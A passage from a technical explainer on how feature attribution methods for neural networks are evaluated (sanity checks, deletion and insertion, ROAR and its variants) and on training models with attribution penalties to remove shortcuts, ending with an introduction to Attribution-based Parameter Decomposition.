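The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradients are 5, −3, 2 and −1. Gradient times input is then 0, 0, 2 and −1. If random weights change the gradients to −4, 6, −1 and 2, the product becomes 0, 0, −1 and 2. Both maps are zero on the first two pixels and nonzero on the last two, although the signs have flipped.

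Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The results looked strikingly similar, most of all for Guided Backprop. An edge detector would draw much the same outline of a bird without using the network, so an outlined bird in a map does not show that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

Passing one of these tests shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass the weight test, even though its scores would be meaningless.

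### The dispute over the tasks

An attribution method may also fail the weight test even if it is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the test. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. An untrained network may already respond to the digit, so the maps for the untrained and trained networks could both highlight it. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method worked perfectly.

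They built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed from those of an untrained network. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer them to Guided Backprop.

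The evidence, which consists of example maps, shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it can explain why a network chose one class over another. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random other class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.98 for Guided Backprop, 0.9999 for the related method Deconvolution, and 0.61 for integrated gradients, although the last average also includes a second type of classifier. Most of the photographs show one main object, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection may apply here too.

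Researchers can also design a method to pass the sanity checks. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every class. They keep a pixel's score for the chosen class only if it is positive and the highest of any class, or negative and the lowest. They set all other scores to zero.

In a network with random weights, every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel. With 1,000 classes, the chosen class has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of each, so about 99.8% of the map goes blank. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much larger logit than the others and keeps more of its pixels. The maps therefore change drastically under randomisation, as Gupta and Arora intended, but this doesn't make the surviving scores any more accurate.

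Passing a randomisation test is at most a necessary condition for an attribution method to be correct, and only on tasks where a correct map for the trained network would look different from a map for the random one.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the pixels by score, replaces them starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability the network gives to the class it originally predicted after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a good ranking should make the probability rise quickly.

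Suppose an image has four patches. Method A ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and method B ranks them in reverse.

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with the whole image counted as a width of 1. A lower area is better for deletion, so method A does better on this test. Method A's insertion curve is method B's deletion curve read backwards, because restoring patch 1 gives the same image as deleting patches 4, 3 and 2. Method A's insertion area is therefore 0.575, and for insertion a higher area is better.

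Some papers report the average drop in probability instead. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define it for L steps as

average drop = [1/(L + 1)] × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [f(original image) − f(image after k steps)]

and then average over all images. Method A gets 0.56 and method B 0.34.

These are real interventions on the network being explained, and they correctly measure the effect of replacing those pixels with that value. But the drop may not measure how much the network uses the pixels in ordinary images, because an image full of grey patches is unlike anything in its training data.

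Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

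The replacement value also affects the result. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then kept only the two highest-ranked of each image's 784 pixels. Accuracy was 99.5% when the other pixels were set to the dataset's average value and 78.7% when they were set to the image's minimum value. Keeping two random pixels gave 55%.

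Subramanian and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss, which they calculated from the correct label, so the choice of pixels could reveal that label. The 99.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that two pixels were enough for the network to recognise a digit.

Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. Kavak and Wachinger ran 13 versions of attribution methods on six combinations of dataset and classifier. The absolute value of the gradient came last on deletion (area 0.280) but sixth on insertion (0.346). On one of the two classifiers, they also tested Deconvolution, whose maps barely depend on the class. It got a good deletion area of 0.158 but an insertion area of only 0.117.

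### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to the original network. They score the pixels in every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution method.

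Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random pixel choices at every level from 10% to 90%, on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the measured accuracy is then that of a new network. In the earlier example of a network that predicts disease from a watermark on X-rays, a correct map highlights the watermark, so ROAR removes it. The new network can learn to use the diseased tissue instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the correct map gets a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy this way, and suggest watching for a sudden fall when more of the input is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR is better at showing which features matter in the dataset than which matter to a particular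 model.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration can be read this way. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the other 12 at the top. As they removed those 12, accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, but held until all 12 were gone if they did. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right result.

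But the 12 features contain the same noise as the informative four, so a linear model can use them to cancel that noise. Removing them from the original model would then reduce its accuracy because it depends on them. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry the label, but these can differ from the features the original model uses.

The new network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes are an extra cue. For example, if an attribution method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the network could still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

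ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 damaged datasets, including some for a version that keeps the top pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which took 120 runs on small images. ImageNet would have required too much computation. ROAR gives only one result per method, so it can't show whether the map for a particular image is right.

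### Why ROAR ranked good methods below chance

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace a method's worse-than-random performance to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image. Those pixels often lie on the object, because they are evidence for a similar class as well as for the correct one. A new network can use them to classify the image.

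Ranking by absolute value removes them. For integrated gradients, this lowered accuracy to 6% below the level under random removal in one of their examples. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their basic methods slightly outperformed random choices once they squared the scores. Squaring alone did not explain the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

The shape of the removed area may explain part of the rest. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used any information about the network. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

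| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing rectangle. So a rectangle that explains nothing can still score far better on ROAR than scattered pixels do.

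Blurring a map makes its high scores clump, so it should improve the ROAR result too. Song and colleagues found that one kind of blurring improved it in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. For ROAD, a later variant with a different removal procedure, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with the best methods.

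Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this from the data processing inequality, the information theory theorem that processing a signal can't increase what it reveals about its source. They also construct a case where the ROAR result improves while the map loses all its information about the model. Each image has two random binary pixels, and its label is the value of pixel 1. The original map points to pixel 1 or pixel 2 depending on the model, so removing the chosen pixel sometimes leaves the label visible. A processing step then makes every map point to pixel 1. Removing pixel 1 always destroys the label, which gives the best possible ROAR result, but the maps are identical for every model.

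### Keeping the top pixels instead

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. In their fastest version, they freeze the original network's hidden layers and retrain only its final layer, which keeps the test closer to the model being explained. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They combine this test with a second one that removes pixels in order of absolute score, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

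| Network and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated gradients usually scores best on Cai and colleagues' test. They expected this on theoretical grounds and treat it as evidence that the test works. That argument is partly circular, because the purpose of a test is to check such expectations. Their test also replaces removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour the method. Its collapse on SwinT, a transformer, is more informative because it went against their expectation. They suggest that saturation or cancellation along the path caused it. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², for example, the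 gradient is zero everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs score zero even though removing either one changes the output.

Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping only the top pixels and fully retraining the model, and found that this barely distinguished between the attribution methods. The two papers therefore disagree about whether the test is useful.

### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

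Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. They train one new network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels, and another on images that keep only the bottom k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

Random scores give zero on average, and a negative value means the low-ranked pixels were more useful. Gradients had positive values for small networks on photographs of house numbers, but did no better than random scores on pictures of clothing. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever k was below 40%. The values were mostly positive for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, small input changes designed to cause errors.

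DiffROAR still measures newly trained networks, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions.

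Gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks but only the digit in adversarially trained ones. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of the block without the digit feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, training can lead to a solution whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal might appear and zero in blocks where it never does.

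Whether this counts as an error depends on what the gradient is supposed to measure. Take the linear model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, where one input is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. If x₃ = 1, the gradient is 1 for all five inputs, although only x₃ produced this output. Gradient times input gives 1 to x₃ and 0 to the others. BlockMNIST shows that gradients can't be relied on to find the evidence in a particular image, even when they correctly describe the effect of small changes to the image.

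### How far the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues tested the metrics themselves, using four attribution methods and an edge detector on one CIFAR-10 classifier. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input came out best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came out best if they used random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should preserve the output if the ranking is good, the order reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

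The reversal occurs partly because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of flat colour, which the network can lose without much harm. Another reason is that gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, so deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first removes the most strongly negative pixels before the irrelevant ones.

They also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, a method that was easy to rank consistently. Another metric correlates each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Across images, its correlation with the deletion metric was between 0.00 and 0.34,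 depending on the attribution method.

When alpha is low, a method's average result is a poor guide to whether to trust it on the next image. The metric may still be sound, because different methods may be better for different images. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they claim to show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise using several metrics and checking how each one responds to changes such as a different replacement colour.

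The table lists what a researcher can conclude from each test. A false alarm is a bad result for a method that is right about the model, and a miss is a good result for a method that is wrong.

| Test | Claim that a bad result counts against | Cost | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map reflects what the network learned | New maps, no training | Images with only one object | Any method that reacts to the weights, however wrongly |
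| Randomise the labels | The map reflects the link between images and labels | One extra training run | Images with only one object | Wrong scores that change with the labels |
| Compare maps for two classes | The map explains this class in particular | One extra map per image | Classes that share evidence | Wrong scores that vary by class |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking predicts the effect of replacing pixels with the chosen value | One run of the network per step | A replacement value that doesn't suit the method | Rankings that produce unusually confusing images |
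| ROAR | The method finds the pixels that a new network needs | One training run per method, level and repeat | Redundant evidence; negative scores left in the image | Blurred maps and solid blocks |
| DiffROAR | High-ranked pixels are more useful to a new network than low-ranked ones | Two training runs per method, level and repeat | Pixels that only the original network relies on | Masks whose shape reveals the class |
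| Keep the top pixels and retrain the last layer | The top pixels preserve what the original hidden layers need | About 1% of full retraining | A replacement value that differs from the method's baseline | Masks whose shape reveals the class |

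## Training a model to have the right attributions

A developer who finds from an attribution map that a bird classifier relies on the sky can penalise high scores on the sky during training. Researchers call this explanation regularisation or explanation-guided learning. It needs a human rationale for at least some training examples, which is a marking of the words or pixels that people think should decide the label. Training adds λ times an explanation loss to the classification loss, where

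explanation loss = difference between the attribution map and the rationale

The attribution method inside the loss is called the guided attribution. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that masks from off-the-shelf segmentation tools can be imprecise enough to make the model worse.

### The original penalty

The idea of putting input gradients into the loss in this way comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their annotators mark what is irrelevant. Let A be 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of class k. The penalty is

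λ × Σₙ Σ_d [ A(n, d) × ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log p(n, k) ]²

The method does not require large gradients on the relevant features, because those gradients should be small when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Ross and colleagues' main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient inside the squares brought accuracy back to the level for digits without squares. In another test, they joined flower measurements to tumour measurements so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made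 almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty. Because these tests change the inputs, they show that a penalty on attributions can change the evidence a network uses.

The general hope behind the method is that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", constraining the explanations should bring the behaviour into line too. Whether the method works therefore depends on faithfulness, but the loss measures only plausibility.

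### Two ways for the loss to fall

The penalty falls if the network stops using the sky, but training can also lower it by changing the attribution score while the network still uses the sky. Suppose b is 1 when an image contains a shortcut and 0 otherwise, and consider three possible models for the probability of "bird".

| Output | Gradient at b = 1 | Squared gradient | Change when the shortcut is removed |
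|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| sigmoid(12b − 6) | 0.030 | 0.0009 | −0.995 |

Suppose a developer starts with the model 0.25 + 0.5b and the penalty drops almost to zero during training. The new model might ignore the shortcut or depend on it twice as much, and the developer can't tell which from the penalty. The penalty can be near zero in the second case because of saturation, as in the earlier sigmoid example. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, which stays large in this case, but hidden units can also saturate.

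The classification loss makes the problem worse. As long as the shortcut predicts the training labels, a network that drops it may fit those labels less well, while changing only the attribution score doesn't affect the fit. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) point out in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that attribution maps can change while predictions stay the same. The guided attribution can't show whether training made the network drop the shortcut or changed only the score, so that has to be tested another way.

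### Guiding the last layer of a language model

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for the answer in attribution methods that they had kept out of the loss. They trained a language model to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, with rationales marking the words that carry the sentiment. They guided one of three attributions:

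- Top-layer attention, the attention weights in the model's last layer.
- Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.
- Gradient times input.

They also computed scores with ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the whole model and take too much computation to use in training. They measured plausibility by AUROC (in per cent), which shows how well the scores rank words in the rationale above the rest. Random scores would get about 50. The last two columns below give the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, on reviews from the same collection and on longer reviews from IMDB, averaged over 15 training runs.

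| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Gradient × input guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
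| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| Gradient × input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 83.4 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised its plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6, but the plausibility scores of rollout, gradient times input and DecompX hardly changed. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because it includes the last layer along with the others. The higher attention score therefore doesn't show by itself that the model learned to use the right words.

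The layer-by-layer results suggest why. Ferreira and colleagues computed plausibility at each layer and found that guidance changed it only at the top. By the last layer, the activation at the word "great" also carries information from the rest of the review, mixed in by earlier layers that the penalty doesn't cover. The last layer can therefore attend to "great" and still pass on evidence from the director's name.

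Guiding rollout or gradient times input did little even to the guided scores. Ferreira and colleagues traced this to λ. They had chosen its value by how well the model classified reviews, and larger values lowered the explanation loss but raised the classification loss. So they reversed the priorities and required the explanation loss to stay below a bound b:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

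They set b close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the explanation loss alone. The bottom three rows of the table show the results. Constraining top-layer attention still left DecompX unchanged. Constraining rollout raised every attribution at all layers, including DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3. This looks like a real change in the words the model uses, but the F1 score fell by 3.3 points on reviews from the same source and by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other collections. Constraining gradient times input lowered F1 even more on some of them.

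The drop in accuracy may mean that words outside the rationale carry useful evidence, or only that the bound was too strict. Either way, the drop undermines the usual explanation of why guidance helps on unfamiliar data. The models with guided attention did slightly better on the other collections, by 2 points on one and less on the rest, but the held-out methods showed little change in which words the models used. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that much of the gain came from fewer training runs generalising badly.

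The study covers one model and one task, and it measures reliance only through other attribution methods, which can be wrong too. Nobody removed or replaced words to see what the guided models depended on.

### Three planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, provided that kind of evidence for images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Each version of the dataset had one planted shortcut, either a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

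They compared four additions to the loss, all of which use the garment's outline as the rationale. Two include the outline in the attribution penalty, and two use it to edit the training images.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the garment |
| Alignment | A penalty on any mismatch between the attribution map and the garment's outline |
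| Sufficiency | Copies of the images showing only the garment on a plain background, with the same label |
| Uncertainty | Copies with the garment covered, for which the network should give every class the same probability |

Invariance and alignment improved the attribution maps most, raising the share of attribution that falls on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency, which changes the training data instead of the attributions, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains for all the objectives are, if anything, overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same test.

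The 14-point improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the training loss rewards the same number that the evaluation reports. The invariance penalty adds up the normalised attribution outside the garment, which for a gradient map is exactly one minus the share inside it. Dembinsky and colleagues also computed the share with six attribution methods. They had guided plain gradients during training, and the improvement carried over well to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. It was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which all work by altering the input. A held-out method from the same family as the guided one is therefore a weak check.

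To measure reliance directly, they tested the networks on images containing only the garment and on images containing only the shortcut:

preference for the garment = accuracy with only the garment − accuracy with only the shortcut

Before guidance, networks trained with the coloured square were more accurate on the square alone than on the garment alone, at every strength of shortcut. Sufficiency shifted networks towards the garment most reliably, both for the square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and alignment produced smaller, less consistent shifts. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often lowered it on the garment alone too. No form of guidance worked reliably for the colour cast, because it also covers the garment and cutting out the background doesn't remove it.

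Sufficiency scores well on this measure partly because the extra training images it adds resemble the garment-only test images. Both replace everything except the garment with the dataset's average colour. A network trained on such images should do well on them whether or not it uses the shortcut in ordinary images. The gain in accuracy with random shortcuts is better evidence, because those test images have normal backgrounds.

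The study's last measure, fidelity, combines two deletion tests, one starting with the highest-scoring pixels and the other with the lowest. With strongly predictive backgrounds, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and the preference for the garment, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. With the strongest coloured-square shortcut, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps' emphasis on the garment had increased more than the network's use of it.

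If a network relies on the coloured square, an accurate attribution map highlights the square, so high fidelity also doesn't show that the network uses good evidence.

### Gains that survive with random rationales

Better accuracy after guidance doesn't prove that the network learned anything from the human rationales. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two guidance methods for answering questions about images. On a test where the distribution of answers differed from that in training, one method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and the other raised it to 49.1%. Accuracy also improved when random image regions replaced the human rationales, even when the regions changed on every pass through the data. With the human rationales, training accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points, so the penalty may have helped mainly by keeping the network from fitting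 the training answers too closely.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, ran the same control and got a better result. VisFIS is the combination of four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later adapted. It raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on questions about computer-generated scenes whose answers were distributed differently from those in training. With random rationales, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the gain came from the human markings. Alignment alone added 4.8 points, far more than attribution penalties added in the study of planted shortcuts. Some of the difference may be because VisFIS gives attributions to whole objects, already detected by a separate network, rather than to pixels.

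Yet the full VisFIS model's attributions agreed less with the human rationales than the unguided model's did (a rank correlation of about 0.23, down from 0.29). Ying and colleagues also compared about 4 million individual predictions. When an explanation was faithful by their deletion-style tests, the model had about a 90% chance of being correct if the explanation was highly plausible, and about a 12.5% chance if it was highly implausible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to correctness. These are correlations, but they fit the condition that Ross and colleagues set out at the start.

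Similar caution applies to medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from one side of the body, and in the test data the pattern was reversed. The table gives the AUROC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and the overlap between the integrated gradients map and the region that doctors marked.

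| Training | AUROC | Overlap with the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalise gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalise changes in hidden activations when pixels outside the region are shuffled | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The network that predicted best had the worst attribution map. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the region and still respond to similar patterns outside it. A confounder can also lie inside the region, where no mask will exclude it. Their experiments used small samples and large shifts. On their artificial images, networks with better maps did also predict better.

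In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) guided last-layer attention in four language models on 14 versions of six text datasets. This helped on average in only 6 to 8 of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest success was with BERT, whose F1 score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics it hadn't seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models showed no similar benefit, and each result comes from only three runs.

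Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, suggest that such mixed results arise partly because the gradients of the classification loss and the explanation loss can point in opposite directions, so the weights either barely move or settle in a poor solution. In their experiments with small datasets, Ross and colleagues' penalty rarely beat training on labels alone.

They also tested what a network had learned by training it to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones, and then showing it bare triangles and circles. With 1,000 balanced training images, networks trained on labels alone got 84.6% right, those with the gradient penalty got 82.2%, and those trained with their own method got 91.6%. Their method alternates between training on the labels and training the network so that its hidden features for the full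 image resemble those for the marked part alone.

### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

The strongest results for an attribution penalty come from Ghitu and colleagues, who changed what the penalty measures. The original checks the gradient only at each training example. Theirs searches for the largest gradient anywhere nearby. With m equal to 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, the penalty is

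λ × max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here ξ is a change to the input, ε limits its size, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so the search alters only the irrelevant features.

In the earlier example with output sigmoid(12b − 6), the gradient is 0.030 at b = 1, 0.31 at b = 0.8 and 3 at b = 0.5, so a wide enough search would expose the dependence on b. If the penalty keeps the gradient with respect to the irrelevant features at or below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those features by a distance ε can change the output by at most δε. A small enough δ therefore limits how much the model can depend on them, at least for changes of that size.

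Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and the second searches by gradient steps, but both can miss the maximum. The third, the certified version, uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group of test examples where it does worst. This is often a group where the shortcut misleads the model.

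| Dataset | No guidance | Original penalty | Random sampling | Gradient search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with planted squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with planted words | 0.1 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Photographs of plants | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

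Worst-group accuracy measures behaviour, so these gains can't come from better-looking maps alone. The certified version beat the original penalty on both sets of photographs, which have shortcuts that nobody planted. Some results are noisy. On the plant photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 21 points for the original penalty and 29 for random sampling. On the two datasets with planted squares, the certified version kept most of its accuracy when only 20% of the training images had their irrelevant features marked.

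The main comparison leaves out training on edited images, which did best in the study by Dembinsky and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that a better attribution penalty can work well, but it doesn't show that a developer who already has the rationales should use them in a penalty rather than to edit the data.

### An audit of a guided model

To check whether guidance changed the evidence the model uses or only its attribution scores, a developer can keep one attribution method out of the loss and then change the inputs. The steps below use the earlier example of a classifier that relies on the sky to recognise birds.

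1. Before training, choose a held-out attribution method that works differently from the guided one. If the loss uses gradients, covering parts of the image is a better choice than integrated gradients. Don't use the held-out scores to choose λ or to decide when to stop training, or they will become part of what training optimises.
2. Train four versions of the model, with several runs of each: one without guidance, one with the human rationales, one with random rationales, and one without an attribution penalty but with extra training images that show only the bird.
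3. Check that the guided score has moved. If it hasn't, λ may be too small, and the audit says nothing yet about whether guidance can work.
4. Compute the held-out scores for all four versions. For a language model, do this at several layers.
5. Put birds on backgrounds taken from photographs of other animals, and put the other animals against the sky. Record how often the prediction follows the background instead of the animal. Use backgrounds or fill colours that no version saw in its edited training images.
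6. Report accuracy on ordinary test images and on images where the background is unrelated to the label. A model that gives up a shortcut may lose accuracy where the shortcut still works, so a drop on ordinary images alone doesn't count against it.

Suppose guidance raises the share of attribution on the bird from 50% to 75%, while the share of predictions that follow the background only falls from 40% to 38%. The attribution map has improved, but the model relies on the background almost as much as before. The table lists the main patterns a developer may see.

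| Guided score | Held-out score | Predictions that follow the background | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Unchanged | Unchanged | Training changed the score but not the evidence |
| Better | Better | Unchanged | Both attribution methods miss the remaining dependence |
| Better | Better | Fewer | The model relies less on the background |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer | Something other than the guided score changed the model; compare the version with random rationales |

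When the held-out scores and the results on changed inputs lead to different conclusions about whether the model depends on the background, the developer should trust the results on changed inputs, because they measure the dependence the developer wanted to remove. But they cover only the shortcuts the developer thought to vary. If the bird photographs also share a colour cast, swapping the backgrounds will leave the cast on the bird, so the test has to change the colour as well.

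## Selecting components by attribution inside a training loss

Guidance adds an attribution score to the loss as a penalty. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, instead uses the score to select which parameter components to train. The network being decomposed is already trained, and APD doesn't change its weights.

One component might store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all the network's weights. Removing this vector should change the network's output on inputs that use the fact, but not on any other input.

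In a good decomposition, the components add up to the original weights, the network needs only a few of them for any one input, and each component is simple, meaning its matrices have low rank. A rank-1 matrix reads one input direction and writes one output direction, while a rank-50 matrix reads and writes 50. If components did not have to be simple, a single component equal to the whole network would meet the other two conditions.

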